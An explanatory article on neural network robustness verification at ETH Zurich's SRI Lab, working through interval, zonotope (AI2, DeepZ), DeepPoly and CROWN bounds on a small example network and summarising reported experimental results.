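# Neural network verification and certified training at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab

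## What does it mean to prove a neural network robust?

Neural network verification tries to prove how a trained network behaves on every input in a given set, including inputs it will never be run on. The most studied property is robustness, which means that small changes to an input, such as faint noise on a photograph, don't change the network's answer. From 2018 on, the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems (SRI) Lab at ETH Zurich approached robustness with abstract interpretation, a method computer scientists had used since the 1970s to prove facts about ordinary programs. The lab built tools that check networks after training, as well as training methods that produce networks on which these checks succeed more often.

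### Networks and adversarial examples

Verification treats a trained network as a fixed mathematical function f. An image classifier takes a list of pixel brightness values and returns one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. The network computes these scores in layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming vector x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies a simple non-linear function to each entry of Wx + b. Most work on verification concerns the rectified linear unit, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Once training has set W and b, f consists only of additions, multiplications by constants and comparisons with zero. It is difficult to analyze because there are so many of these operations. A network may have millions of weights, and no single weight has a meaning that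 a person could identify.

Such a function can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail on inputs very close to them. An adversarial example is a correctly classified input that someone has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018), the SRI Lab's first paper on the subject, shows a handwritten 0 that an undefended network classifies as a 9 after an attack adds calculated noise. Singh's talk on the lab's work, *Safe and Robust Deep Learning*, describes similar failures in a speech recogniser, which transcribes any phrase an attacker chooses once the recording contains the right noise, and in a driving network, which steers into a guardrail when given an altered view of the road.

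### Local robustness

Proving that no adversarial example exists requires a definition of which alterations count as small. The usual choice is the maximum norm, which measures the distance between two images by the largest change to any single pixel. Given an input x and a perturbation radius ε, the ε-ball around x contains every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all pixels i. At ε = 8/255, for instance, a pixel with brightness 100 on a scale of 0 to 255 may take any value from 92 to 108, and every other pixel may independently change by as much. Because each pixel has its own interval, the ball is geometrically a box.

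If k is the class that the network assigns to x, the network is locally robust at x when f(x′)ₖ > f(x′)ⱼ for every x′ in the ball and every other class j. In *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) describe this in terms of program verification. The ball is a precondition, which specifies the inputs to consider, and the inequality is a postcondition that the outputs must satisfy.

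This definition has two limits. First, the ball only approximates the changes that should not matter. Rotating an image by a few degrees can change individual pixel values by far more than 8/255, which puts the rotated image outside the ball even though a person would hardly notice the difference. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) treats rotations as a separate kind of input set for this reason. Second, the property is local, so a proof for one photograph of a car covers only the ball around that photograph. A global property would cover all inputs, but it is hard even to write down for images because a single pixel has no meaning of its own that a rule could refer to.

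### Why testing and attacks cannot settle it

A statement about every point in a set usually can't be checked by trying each point, because there are too many. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ images to test. Gehr and colleagues consider a realistic case in which an attacker may brighten the 84 lightest pixels of a digit 8, and calculate that this allows more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ images with 64-bit numbers.

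An attack is a more targeted search, which typically follows the gradient of the network's scores towards points where the answer is likely to change. If it finds a point where the answer does change, that altered image proves the network is not robust at x. If it finds none, the network may be robust there, or the search may have missed such a point. Even a proof that one particular attack fails covers much less than the ball. Gehr and colleagues proved, for one image and a network trained with a strong defence, that the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single step in a computed direction, cannot succeed with any step size up to 0.3. The proof covers only a line segment through the space of images, so an attack in another direction could still succeed.

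### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a property, and tries to prove or refute that the property holds for every input in the set. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always settles whether the property holds. A program can easily have one quality without the other. One that always answers "unknown" is sound, and one that always answers "proved" is complete in the sense that it always gives a verdict. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 8* (2024), a set of teaching slides, classifies a verifier that is neither sound nor complete as random guessing.

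Researchers in this field do not deliberately give up soundness, since a proof that may be wrong is no better than a test, but they are willing to give up completeness because it can take too much computation. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time of every known algorithm grows faster than any polynomial in the network's size. The difficulty comes from unstable ReLUs, whose input can be either negative or positive within the input set. Each one gives two cases, one where it outputs zero and one where it passes its input on. Within a single combination of cases the network is a linear function and easy to analyse, but n unstable ReLUs give up to 2ⁿ combinations.

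Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues built at Stanford, can still require that much computation, but it tries to avoid most of it. It writes the network as a system of linear equations plus one constraint per ReLU, then searches for a solution with the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear problems. The search may temporarily violate ReLU constraints and repair them later, and it splits a ReLU into its two cases only after five repairs have failed to settle it. The group tested Reluplex on an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, made of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Engineers had run an earlier version of the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but this left all the situations in between unexamined. With Reluplex, the group proved, among other things, that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain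 situations with another aircraft directly ahead. They also found an error in one network.

They also checked local robustness around five inputs. For one input, they found an adversarial example within radius 0.05 and proved that none exists within 0.025. For another, proving robustness took 6 seconds at radius 0.01 and about four hours at radius 0.1.

Those networks had five inputs. When Gehr and colleagues ran Reluplex on digit classifiers, with a limit of one hour per property, it could handle up to about 600 neurons. On a network of 1,200 neurons, it proved 3 of 60 robustness properties, while their own incomplete tool proved 57. On 1,800 neurons, Reluplex proved none and their tool proved 45, though Reluplex did refute some properties by producing counterexamples, which their tool could not do. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the exact approach to convolutional networks, which are common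 in image recognition and use layers that slide the same small filter across the picture.

### Abstract interpretation

The incomplete tool used abstract interpretation, a program analysis theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 to answer questions such as whether an array index can ever run past the end of the array. No algorithm can answer such questions correctly for all programs. Patrick Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation Based Formal Methods and Future Challenges* explains that approximation is therefore unavoidable, and that abstract interpretation is a theory of how to approximate without losing soundness. For ReLU networks, the reason to approximate is slightly different, since an exact answer can always be computed in principle but may take too long in practice.

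The method has three steps.

1. Enclose all the inputs in a simple shape. The family of shapes one allows, for instance boxes, is the abstract domain.
2. Push the shape through the program one operation at a time. For each operation the domain needs a transfer function, a rule that takes a shape and returns a new shape containing every value the operation could produce from any point of the old one.
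3. Check the property on the final shape. If every point of the shape satisfies it, then so does every real output, because the real outputs all lie inside.

Soundness follows from the second step. If each rule errs only by including too much, a chain of such rules does too, however long it is. The final shape may therefore contain points that no input produces. If one of these points violates the property, the proof fails even if the property is true, and the verifier returns "unknown".

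How often that happens depends on the shapes. Gehr and colleagues give the example of four points, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them contains nine points with whole-number coordinates, a zonotope (a kind of symmetrical polygon) contains seven, and a general polygon contains five. Tighter shapes require more computation. In their experiments, analyses with general polyhedra, which extend polygons to higher dimensions, took several days on even the smallest networks.

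### Why a programming-languages group saw a program

The SRI Lab is part of ETH Zurich's computer science department, and its original field was programming languages. Its head, Martin Vechev, came to ETH from IBM Research. According to the lab's website, he chaired the programme of PLDI, a leading programming-languages conference, in 2017 and won the field's Robin Milner award for young researchers. Two companies grew out of the lab. DeepCode looked for errors in code, and ChainSecurity proved properties of decentralised software. Several of the researchers behind the early verification papers had already developed relevant methods. Gagandeep Singh, Markus Püschel and Vechev had published a faster way of computing with polyhedra in 2017. Swarat Chaudhuri, who worked on AI2 as a visitor from Rice University, had studied how to prove that ordinary programs respond smoothly to small changes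 in their inputs.

To people with this background a trained network looks like source code of an unusually plain kind. Here is a small one, with inputs x1 and x2:

```
s = x1 + x2
d = x1 - x2
a = max(0, s)
b = max(0, d)
p = max(0, a + b)
q = max(0, a - b)
y = p + q + 1
```

Loops cause most of the trouble in traditional program analysis, because the analyst has to find a statement that stays true however often the loop runs. A neural network has no loops, just one pass from input to output, but it is difficult to analyze for other reasons. Gehr and colleagues compare networks to circuits, which lack the elaborate constructs of programming languages but can be enormous. Singh and colleagues add in their 2025 monograph that the shapes designed for ordinary programs suit networks badly because networks contain so many non-linear steps. Researchers could therefore keep the framework but had to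 do new work on the abstract domains.

### The example with intervals

The simplest abstract domain keeps one interval for each variable. Its transfer functions are those of interval arithmetic. Addition combines matching ends, so [l₁, u₁] + [l₂, u₂] = [l₁ + l₂, u₁ + u₂], while subtraction combines opposite ends, so [l₁, u₁] − [l₂, u₂] = [l₁ − u₂, u₁ − l₂]. ReLU turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Interval bound propagation (IBP) applies these rules layer by layer and takes little more computation than running the network twice.

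The small program above is a version of the network Singh and colleagues used to introduce their 2019 domain. Suppose x1 and x2 can each take any value in [−1, 1], which is the ball of radius 1 around (0, 0). The interval pass then gives the bounds in the middle column.

| Quantity | Interval pass | True range |
|---|---|---|
| s = x1 + x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| d = x1 − x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
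| a = ReLU(s) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| b = ReLU(d) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| a + b | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| a − b | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| p = ReLU(a + b) | [0, 4] | [0, 2] |
| q = ReLU(a − b) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| y = p + q + 1 | [1, 7] | [1, 5] |

The true range of y is 1 to 5. Neither a nor b is negative, so p equals a + b, and y simplifies to 1 + max(a + b, 2a). This is smallest when a and b are both zero, for instance at x1 = −1 and x2 = 0, where y = 1. It is largest at x1 = x2 = 1, where a = 2, b = 0 and y = 5.

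The interval pass therefore proves that y > 0, since every number in [1, 7] is positive. It cannot prove that y < 6, although this is also true. The result is sound, because [1, 7] contains the true range [1, 5], but the method is incomplete. The table shows where it loses precision. All the bounds are exact until the line for a + b, where the addition rule combines a = 2 with b = 2. No input produces both values, because a = 2 requires both inputs to equal 1, which makes b = 0. The rule allows this combination because the intervals for a and b are separate and don't record that the two variables share inputs.

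The same loss of information matters more for a classifier, because its decision depends on comparing outputs. In the original network, q is a second output, and y always exceeds it by at least 1, because y − q = p + 1 and p is never negative. The intervals alone cannot prove this, since the best lower bound they give for y − q is 1 − 2 = −1. Singh uses this failure to motivate domains that record relations between variables, such as zonotopes and DeepPoly, which the lab designed in 2019.

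### Three ways to count accuracy

A verifier checks one input at a time, so researchers evaluate a network by combining the results over a test set. Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at the stated radius. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried. Both robust measures require the answer to be correct as well as stable, because a network that returns the same class for every input is perfectly robust but useless.

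The quantity that one would really like to know is a fourth, the true robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly throughout the ball. For large networks it is usually out of reach, but the other measures enclose it:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy ≤ standard accuracy

The first inequality follows from soundness. A sound verifier proves only true statements, so the network is robust at every input that counts towards certified accuracy, and the certified share of inputs cannot exceed the share that is truly robust. The second holds because an attack cannot find an adversarial example where none exists, so every truly robust input is still classified correctly under attack. The third holds because the ball contains the unperturbed image.

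A low certified accuracy can thus mean either that the network is fragile or that the verifier is too loose. Singh reports results for a network of 558,000 neurons on 500 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The network classified 419 of the images correctly. At a radius of 0.002, HBox, a verifier that needs little computation, proved the network robust on none of them, while GPUPoly, a more precise verifier that runs on graphics processors, proved it robust on 324. The network's certified accuracy was therefore 0% with HBox and 64.8% with GPUPoly, and its true robust accuracy was somewhere between 64.8% and 83.8%.

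## How do zonotopes and DeepPoly bound what a network can output?

Intervals give [1, 7] for the output of the small example network instead of the true range [1, 5], because they don't record that a and b depend on the same inputs. In 2018 and 2019 the SRI Lab published three verifiers that record such dependencies. AI2 and DeepZ use zonotopes, while DeepPoly keeps a pair of linear bounds for each unit. All three represent the weighted sums in a network exactly, and they differ mostly in how they approximate unstable ReLUs.

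### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes each variable as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols:

x = c + α₁ε₁ + α₂ε₂ + … + αₚεₚ

Each noise symbol εᵢ can take any value in [−1, 1]. (The perturbation radius, also written ε, is unrelated.) The lowest value of x is c minus the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and the highest is c plus that sum. A zonotope represents dependence between variables through the noise symbols they share.

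In the example network, x1 and x2 range over [−1, 1], so x1 = ε₁ and x2 = ε₂. Then s = x1 + x2 = ε₁ + ε₂ and d = x1 − x2 = ε₁ − ε₂. Each ranges over [−2, 2], the same range that interval arithmetic gives. If a later step adds s and d, interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4]. In the zonotope, ε₂ cancels, which leaves 2ε₁ and the exact range [−2, 2].

The same method works for any layer of the form Wx + b, because scaling and adding such expressions gives another expression of the same form. The method loses precision only at non-linear steps. A zonotope is symmetric about its centre, but a ReLU flattens part of it and the result is usually no longer symmetric, so the verifier has to enclose it in a new zonotope.

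### AI2: cut, flatten and merge

Gehr and colleagues first expressed all the common layer types as what they call conditional affine transformations, so that AI2 would need only a few transfer functions. A conditional affine transformation computes Wx + b, chooses between several such functions according to conditions like xᵢ ≥ 0 or xᵢ ≥ xⱼ, or chains them together.

A layer of n ReLUs becomes n successive steps. Step i sets the vector's i-th entry to zero if it is negative and otherwise leaves the vector unchanged. A convolutional layer becomes an ordinary matrix, mostly zeros, that repeats the filter's weights once for each filter position. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block of the image, becomes a reordering that puts each block's values together, followed by one case for each value that could be the largest.

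To handle a step with cases, AI2 cuts the shape along the conditions, processes each piece separately and then encloses the results in a single shape. The paper demonstrates this on the zonotope

(1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂, 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃),

which encloses the four points from its comparison of boxes, zonotopes and polygons. A layer replaces the first coordinate with twice itself minus the second and keeps the second, which gives

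(0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃, 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃).

The first coordinate now ranges over [−2, 2], so its ReLU is unstable, and AI2 does the following.

1. It cuts the zonotope where the first coordinate is zero. The two pieces are not themselves zonotopes, so AI2 encloses each in one. Here it restricts ε₂ to [0, 1] for the non-negative piece and to [−1, 0] for the negative piece.
2. It leaves the non-negative piece as it is and sets the first coordinate of the negative piece to zero, which flattens that piece to a line segment.
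3. It encloses both in one zonotope. In this case the segment already lies inside the non-negative piece, so that piece is the result.

The second coordinate lies in [1, 3], so its ReLU changes nothing. The second output minus the first is 2 + ε₃ − ε₂, which is at least 0 because ε₃ ≥ −1 and ε₂ ≤ 1. AI2 has thus proved that the second output is never smaller than the first. It cannot prove that the first output is non-negative, even though a ReLU produces it, because the enclosure from step 1 extends down to −1 and no later step tightens it.

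The merge in step 3 can also lose precision. AI2 can postpone it by using a bounded powerset, which is a set of up to N zonotopes whose union encloses the possible values. This lets AI2 keep both pieces after a cut. Without a limit, the number of pieces could double at every unstable ReLU, so whenever there are more than N, AI2 merges the two whose bounding boxes have the closest centres.

### What AI2 could prove

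Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on 20 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The largest fully connected networks had 1,800 neurons, and the convolutional networks, which earlier sound verifiers could not handle, had up to 53,000. Most tests used brightening instead of the usual ε-ball. Each pixel with a brightness of at least 1 − δ, on a scale from 0 to 1, could independently take any higher value, while darker pixels stayed fixed. Ten images and six values of δ, from 0.001 to 0.085, gave 60 properties per dataset.

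On the MNIST network with 1,800 neurons, intervals proved 11 of the 60 properties and zonotopes proved 43. On the CIFAR-10 network of the same size, intervals proved 25 and zonotopes proved 35. Allowing up to 64 zonotopes added a few more proofs. On the convolutional MNIST network, intervals proved none of the properties once δ reached 0.025, while zonotopes proved 80% of them at both 0.025 and 0.045. AI2 took at most a minute and a half per property on that network, and up to an hour on the convolutional CIFAR-10 network.

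The group also used AI2 to compare defences, which are training methods meant to make attacks fail. For each of 20 random images, they took the direction given by the fast gradient sign method and searched for the longest step that AI2 could prove harmless. As before, each proof covers only attacks in that direction. The average step was 0.026 for an undefended network. Two defences raised it only to 0.031 and 0.042, while adversarial training with a multi-step attack raised it to 0.209. This agreed with earlier evidence that the two weaker defences were insufficient.

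AI2's weak point was its ReLU rule. Merging zonotopes takes a lot of computation, and AI2 has to process the units of a layer one at a time because each cut and merge can change the description of every variable.

### DeepZ: a ReLU rule made for zonotopes

In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) replaced the cutting and merging with a single formula. Their verifier, DeepZ, changes only the expression for the unit being processed.

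Suppose a ReLU's input x lies between l and u. If l is positive, the output is x, and if u is zero or less, the output is 0, so a zonotope can represent both cases exactly. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable, and a zonotope can describe its output only as a multiple of x plus some independent error. In a plot of output against input, this description is a strip between two parallel lines, and the strip must contain the graph of the ReLU. DeepZ chooses the slope λ that minimizes the strip's area.

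For a slope between 0 and 1, the lower edge of the strip is the line λx, which touches the ReLU at x = 0. The upper edge has to clear the ReLU at both ends of the interval. At x = u the ReLU is (1 − λ)u above the lower edge, and at x = l it is −λl above it. The strip must be as high as the larger of these two numbers, and its area is that height times the width u − l. As λ grows, the first number shrinks and the second grows, so the area is smallest where they are equal:

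(1 − λ)u = −λl, which gives λ = u / (u − l).

The height of the strip is then −ul / (u − l). Half of this, μ = −ul / (2(u − l)), is the distance from the middle of the strip to either edge, so the output becomes

ReLU(x) → λx + μ + με_new,

where ε_new is a noise symbol that occurs nowhere else yet. The cost of the step is proportional to the number of noise symbols, and DeepZ can process all the units of a layer in parallel. The analysis slows down as the perturbation radius grows, since more ReLUs become unstable and each one adds a symbol.

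DeepZ was also the first of these verifiers to handle sigmoid and tanh, smooth S-shaped alternatives to ReLU. It chooses strips for them by the same smallest-area principle. On a digit classifier with 610 hidden units, it was faster and much more precise than AI2. It proved exactly as much as Fast-Lin, a verifier by Weng and colleagues that computes equivalent bounds in a different way, and was up to 2.5 times faster. The largest network in the experiments was a convolutional digit classifier with 88,500 hidden units. At a radius of 0.1, DeepZ proved robustness for 97% of the test images, taking an average of 133 seconds each. That network had been trained with DiffAI, a method from the same lab that makes networks easier to verify. An ordinarily trained network of this size would have been far harder to verify.

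### The example with a zonotope

In the example, both s and d range over [−2, 2], so the rule gives λ = 2/4 = 0.5 and μ = 4/8 = 0.5 for each. The ReLUs that compute a and b add the noise symbols ε₃ and ε₄.

| Quantity | Expression | Range |
|---|---|---|
| s | ε₁ + ε₂ | [−2, 2] |
| d | ε₁ − ε₂ | [−2, 2] |
| a = ReLU(s) | 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₃ | [−1, 2] |
| b = ReLU(d) | 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₄ | [−1, 2] |
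| a + b | 1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄ | [−1, 3] |
| a − b | ε₂ + 0.5ε₃ − 0.5ε₄ | [−2, 2] |
| p = ReLU(a + b) | 1.125 + 0.75ε₁ + 0.375ε₃ + 0.375ε₄ + 0.375ε₅ | [−0.75, 3] |
| q = ReLU(a − b) | 0.5 + 0.5ε₂ + 0.25ε₃ − 0.25ε₄ + 0.5ε₆ | [−1, 2] |
| y = p + q + 1 | 2.625 + 0.75ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ + 0.625ε₃ + 0.125ε₄ + 0.375ε₅ + 0.5ε₆ | [−0.25, 5.5] |

The zonotope improves on intervals in the line for a + b. The symbol ε₂ enters a with a plus sign and b with a minus sign, so it cancels, and the upper bound falls from 4 to 3. But the zonotope is less precise in the two lines above. The lower edge of the strip is 0.5s, which equals −1 at s = −2, so the zonotope allows a to be negative, although a ReLU's output never is. The lower bound for a + b is therefore also negative, and the verifier treats the next ReLU as unstable when it is in fact always active. For that ReLU, l = −1 and u = 3, so λ = 0.75 and μ = 0.375,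 and the step adds an error that the interval pass avoids.

The final range is [−0.25, 5.5], which proves that y < 6 but not that y > 0. Of these two bounds, intervals proved only the second, so neither abstract domain is always more precise for networks. A zonotope can describe any box exactly, but its ReLU rule doesn't preserve the fact that the output is non-negative. Both ranges are sound, so a verifier can compute both and keep their overlap, here [1, 5.5].

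The zonotope also proves that y always exceeds q, which intervals could not do. Subtracting the expression for q from the one for y gives p + 1, whose range is [0.25, 4].

### DeepPoly: one line below and one above

Zonotopes require the two edges of a DeepZ strip to be parallel. Singh and colleagues dropped this restriction in DeepPoly. For each variable xᵢ, DeepPoly stores two linear expressions in earlier variables, one never above xᵢ and one never below it, and two numbers, lᵢ and uᵢ, that bound its range. For a weighted sum, both expressions are the sum itself.

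For an unstable ReLU with input x in [l, u], the best upper line runs through the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u):

ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l) / (u − l)

This is also the upper edge of the DeepZ strip. The output is never below 0 and never below x, which gives two natural lower lines. Together with the upper line, they form a triangle, the tightest convex shape around the graph. DeepPoly keeps only one lower line because keeping both would make the number of bounds grow exponentially. If a later sum adds ten such units, each with two lower lines, there are 2¹⁰ ways to combine them into a lower bound for the sum, and that number grows further in deeper layers.

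Any line λx with λ between 0 and 1 would be a valid lower bound, since it never exceeds the larger of 0 and x. DeepPoly uses λ = 0 or λ = 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lower and upper bounds. The area is u(u − l)/2 with λ = 0 and −l(u − l)/2 with λ = 1. DeepPoly therefore chooses λ = 0, which is exact for negative inputs, if at least half of the input range is negative (u ≤ −l). Otherwise it chooses λ = 1, which is exact for positive inputs.

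The resulting shape never has a larger area than the DeepZ strip, whose area is −ul. For l = −1 and u = 3, DeepPoly's area is 2 and the strip's is 3, while for l = −2 and u = 2 both are 4. But neither shape contains the other, so a smaller area does not guarantee tighter bounds on the network's output. With λ = 0, for example, DeepPoly's lower line is tighter than DeepZ's for negative inputs and looser for positive ones.

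### Back-substitution

DeepPoly uses its linear bounds to compute tighter numerical bounds. Suppose it needs an upper bound for a + b. Adding the upper bounds of a and b is quick, but it gives 4 because, like interval arithmetic, it ignores how a and b are related. DeepPoly instead replaces a and b with their linear bounds, then replaces the variables in those bounds, and so on until only the network's inputs remain. Singh and colleagues call this back-substitution.

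For an upper bound, DeepPoly replaces each variable that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each variable that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. For a lower bound, it does the reverse. Each replacement can only loosen the bound, so the result is sound.

In the example s and d range over [−2, 2], so the areas for λ = 0 and λ = 1 are equal, and DeepPoly uses 0. The bounds on the first two ReLUs are

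0 ≤ a ≤ 0.5s + 1 and 0 ≤ b ≤ 0.5d + 1.

For a + b this gives

a + b ≤ 0.5s + 0.5d + 2 = 0.5(x1 + x2) + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The input x2 cancels, just as ε₂ did in the zonotope. The lower bound of a + b is 0, because a and b are both at least 0. The next ReLU is therefore always active, and DeepPoly sets p = a + b exactly. For a − b, back-substitution gives the range [−2, 2], so the ReLU that computes q is unstable and has the bounds 0 ≤ q ≤ 0.5(a − b) + 1.

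The upper bound on the output then follows in three replacements:

- y = p + q + 1 ≤ (a + b) + 0.5(a − b) + 2 = 1.5a + 0.5b + 2
- 1.5a + 0.5b + 2 ≤ 1.5(0.5s + 1) + 0.5(0.5d + 1) + 2 = 0.75s + 0.25d + 4
- 0.75s + 0.25d + 4 = x1 + 0.5x2 + 4 ≤ 5.5

For the lower bound, y ≥ (a + b) + 0 + 1 ≥ 1. DeepPoly's range is [1, 5.5], which proves both y > 0 and y < 6. The remaining error of 0.5 comes entirely from the upper line for b. The bound reaches 5.5 at x1 = x2 = 1, where d = 0 and b is actually 0, but the line gives 1, and b has a coefficient of 0.5 in the sum.

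To compare y with q, DeepPoly adds a variable for their difference and back-substitutes. The first substitution cancels q and leaves p + 1, which has a range of [1, 4].

| Domain | Range of y | Proves y > 0 | Proves y < 6 | Lower bound of y − q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [1, 7] | yes | no | −1 |
| Zonotope | [−0.25, 5.5] | no | yes | 0.25 |
| DeepPoly | [1, 5.5] | yes | yes | 1 |
| Exact | [1, 5] | yes | yes | 1 |

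### Cost and measured precision

Back-substitution takes up most of DeepPoly's computation. In a network of L layers with at most n units each, bounding one unit takes on the order of n²L operations, because the verifier has to pass a row of coefficients back through up to L weight matrices. Bounding all nL units therefore takes on the order of n³L². The ReLU rule takes constant time per unit, whereas with general polyhedra the time for a ReLU can grow exponentially, as Singh notes in a comparison of the two domains. To get a faster answer, a user can stop the substitution at an earlier layer and use the numerical bounds already stored for that layer, but the resulting bounds are looser.

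Singh and colleagues compared DeepPoly with AI2, Fast-Lin and DeepZ on the first 100 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, counting only images that the network classified correctly. On an MNIST network with 610 hidden units, with every tool limited to a single thread, DeepPoly was the fastest and proved robustness for the most images, while AI2 was the slowest and proved it for the fewest. On a larger fully connected MNIST network with 1,810 hidden units, DeepPoly proved robustness for 69% of the images at a radius of 0.01, compared with 46% for DeepZ, and was up to four times faster. On three fully connected CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 0.001, DeepPoly proved robustness for 65%, 53% and 84% of the images, compared with 42%, 33% and 64% for DeepZ.

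The largest difference between DeepZ and DeepPoly was with tanh units. On one adversarially trained network at a radius of 0.015, DeepZ proved 1% of the properties and DeepPoly proved 94%. The tanh curve bends in two directions and fits badly between parallel lines, so allowing the two lines to have different slopes helps more than it does for a ReLU.

On convolutional networks the picture is less one-sided. The following results are for networks trained with DiffAI.

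| Network | Radius | Proved by DeepZ | Proved by DeepPoly | Time, DeepZ | Time, DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 34,688 units | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
| MNIST, 34,688 units | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
| MNIST, 34,688 units | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
| MNIST, 88,500 units | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
| CIFAR-10, 62,464 units | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s | 322 s |
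| CIFAR-10, 62,464 units | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

DeepPoly is three to ten times slower here because each unit in a convolutional layer depends on only a few units in the layer before it, and the zonotope representation makes better use of this. DeepZ also proved one percentage point more on the second row, and slightly more on a smaller network trained with DiffAI at radii up to 0.1. At 0.12 on that smaller network, DeepZ proved 53% and DeepPoly 70%. The paper's statement that DeepPoly was always more precise on these benchmarks is therefore a little too strong. DeepPoly's advantage grows with the radius, and DeepZ does about as well at small radii on networks trained for verification.

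The paper also reports the first proof of robustness to rotation with interpolated pixels. The input set contains every image made by changing each pixel of a handwritten 3 by up to 0.001 and then rotating the image by any angle between −45 and 65 degrees. A single box around all these images is far too loose, since it also contains blends of differently rotated digits. The group therefore divided the range of angles into 220 parts of half a degree each, and each of these into 300 smaller parts. They computed pixel intervals for the smaller parts, combined them into one box per half degree and ran DeepPoly on each box. All 220 runs succeeded, and the proof took about eight minutes. Without the finer division, the half-degree boxes were too loose and the proof failed.

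### CROWN: the same bounds from another direction

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), a group from UCLA, MIT and IBM Research, independently arrived at almost the same method as DeepPoly. Their paper, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which bounds each unit between two lines and passes them back to the input. For an unstable ReLU, CROWN uses the same upper line as DeepPoly and a lower line with slope 0 or 1, also chosen to minimise the area between the lines. Both methods take on the order of n³L² computation for a whole network.

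*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) placed these methods in a common framework. In Fast-Lin and DeepZ, the lower line must have the same slope as the upper line, while CROWN and DeepPoly allow the slopes to differ. The linear methods all replace the two lower sides of the triangle with a single line, as the survey *SoK* (2020) describes.

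Singh and colleagues check whether a property holds on a given input set, while Zhang and colleagues look for the smallest change to an input that could alter the network's answer. Finding that change exactly is NP-complete, so CROWN computes a radius within which no such change exists. It tries a value of ε, raises it if the proof succeeds, lowers it if the proof fails, and repeats until the value settles. CROWN also handles norms other than the maximum norm, because the largest value of a linear bound over a ball has a closed formula for each of the usual norms. For the maximum norm, it is the value at the centre plus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. For x1 + 0.5x2 + 4 with ε = 1, this gives 4 + 1.5 = 5.5, as above.

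The implementations reflect the two groups' backgrounds. DeepPoly builds on ELINA, the lab's library of abstract domains for program analysis. Its bounds stay sound despite floating-point rounding errors, and it supports convolutional layers and max pooling. CROWN is a short Python program that computes the backward pass as a series of matrix multiplications, and Zhang and colleagues tested it only on fully connected networks. They present it as a general method for any activation function that can be enclosed between two lines, and they also try quadratic curves in place of lines. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 neurons per layer, CROWN raised the average radius it could prove from Fast-Lin's 0.00134 to 0.00169, a 26% improvement, while the average time rose from 9 to 17 seconds.

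*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) calls DeepPoly and CROWN mathematically identical. For ReLU networks this holds except when u = −l, where both lower lines leave the same area. DeepPoly then takes slope 0, and CROWN, as Zhang and colleagues define it, takes slope 1. Such ties hardly ever occur with real weights, but the example network happens to have three of them, at s, d and a − b, and they change the outcome completely. With slope 1 the lower bounds are a ≥ s and b ≥ d. The lower bound of a + b drops from 0 to −2, which makes the next ReLU unstable, and the range of a − b widens to [−3, 3], which is still a tie, so q also gets a lower line of slope 1. Carrying the bounds through to the output gives

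- y ≥ 2a + 1 ≥ 2s + 1 ≥ −3
- y ≤ 1.1a + 0.1b + 3.7 ≤ 0.6x1 + 0.5x2 + 4.9 ≤ 6

The range is now [−3, 6] instead of [1, 5.5], and it proves neither y > 0 nor y < 6. Its lower bound is even looser than the one from intervals, so DeepPoly's win in the table above partly depends on how it breaks ties. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) describes the same weakness, noting that a small change in the input bounds can cause a large change in the output bounds. When u moves past −l, the slope jumps from 0 to 1, which affects the bounds in every later layer. The paper still finds DeepPoly tighter than intervals in practice, but this is an empirical result for trained networks, not a theorem.

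The area rule sets the slope for each ReLU separately, without using the property to be proved. Any slope between 0 and 1 is sound, so a verifier can instead search for the slopes that give the best final bound, as α-CROWN, a later version of CROWN, does.

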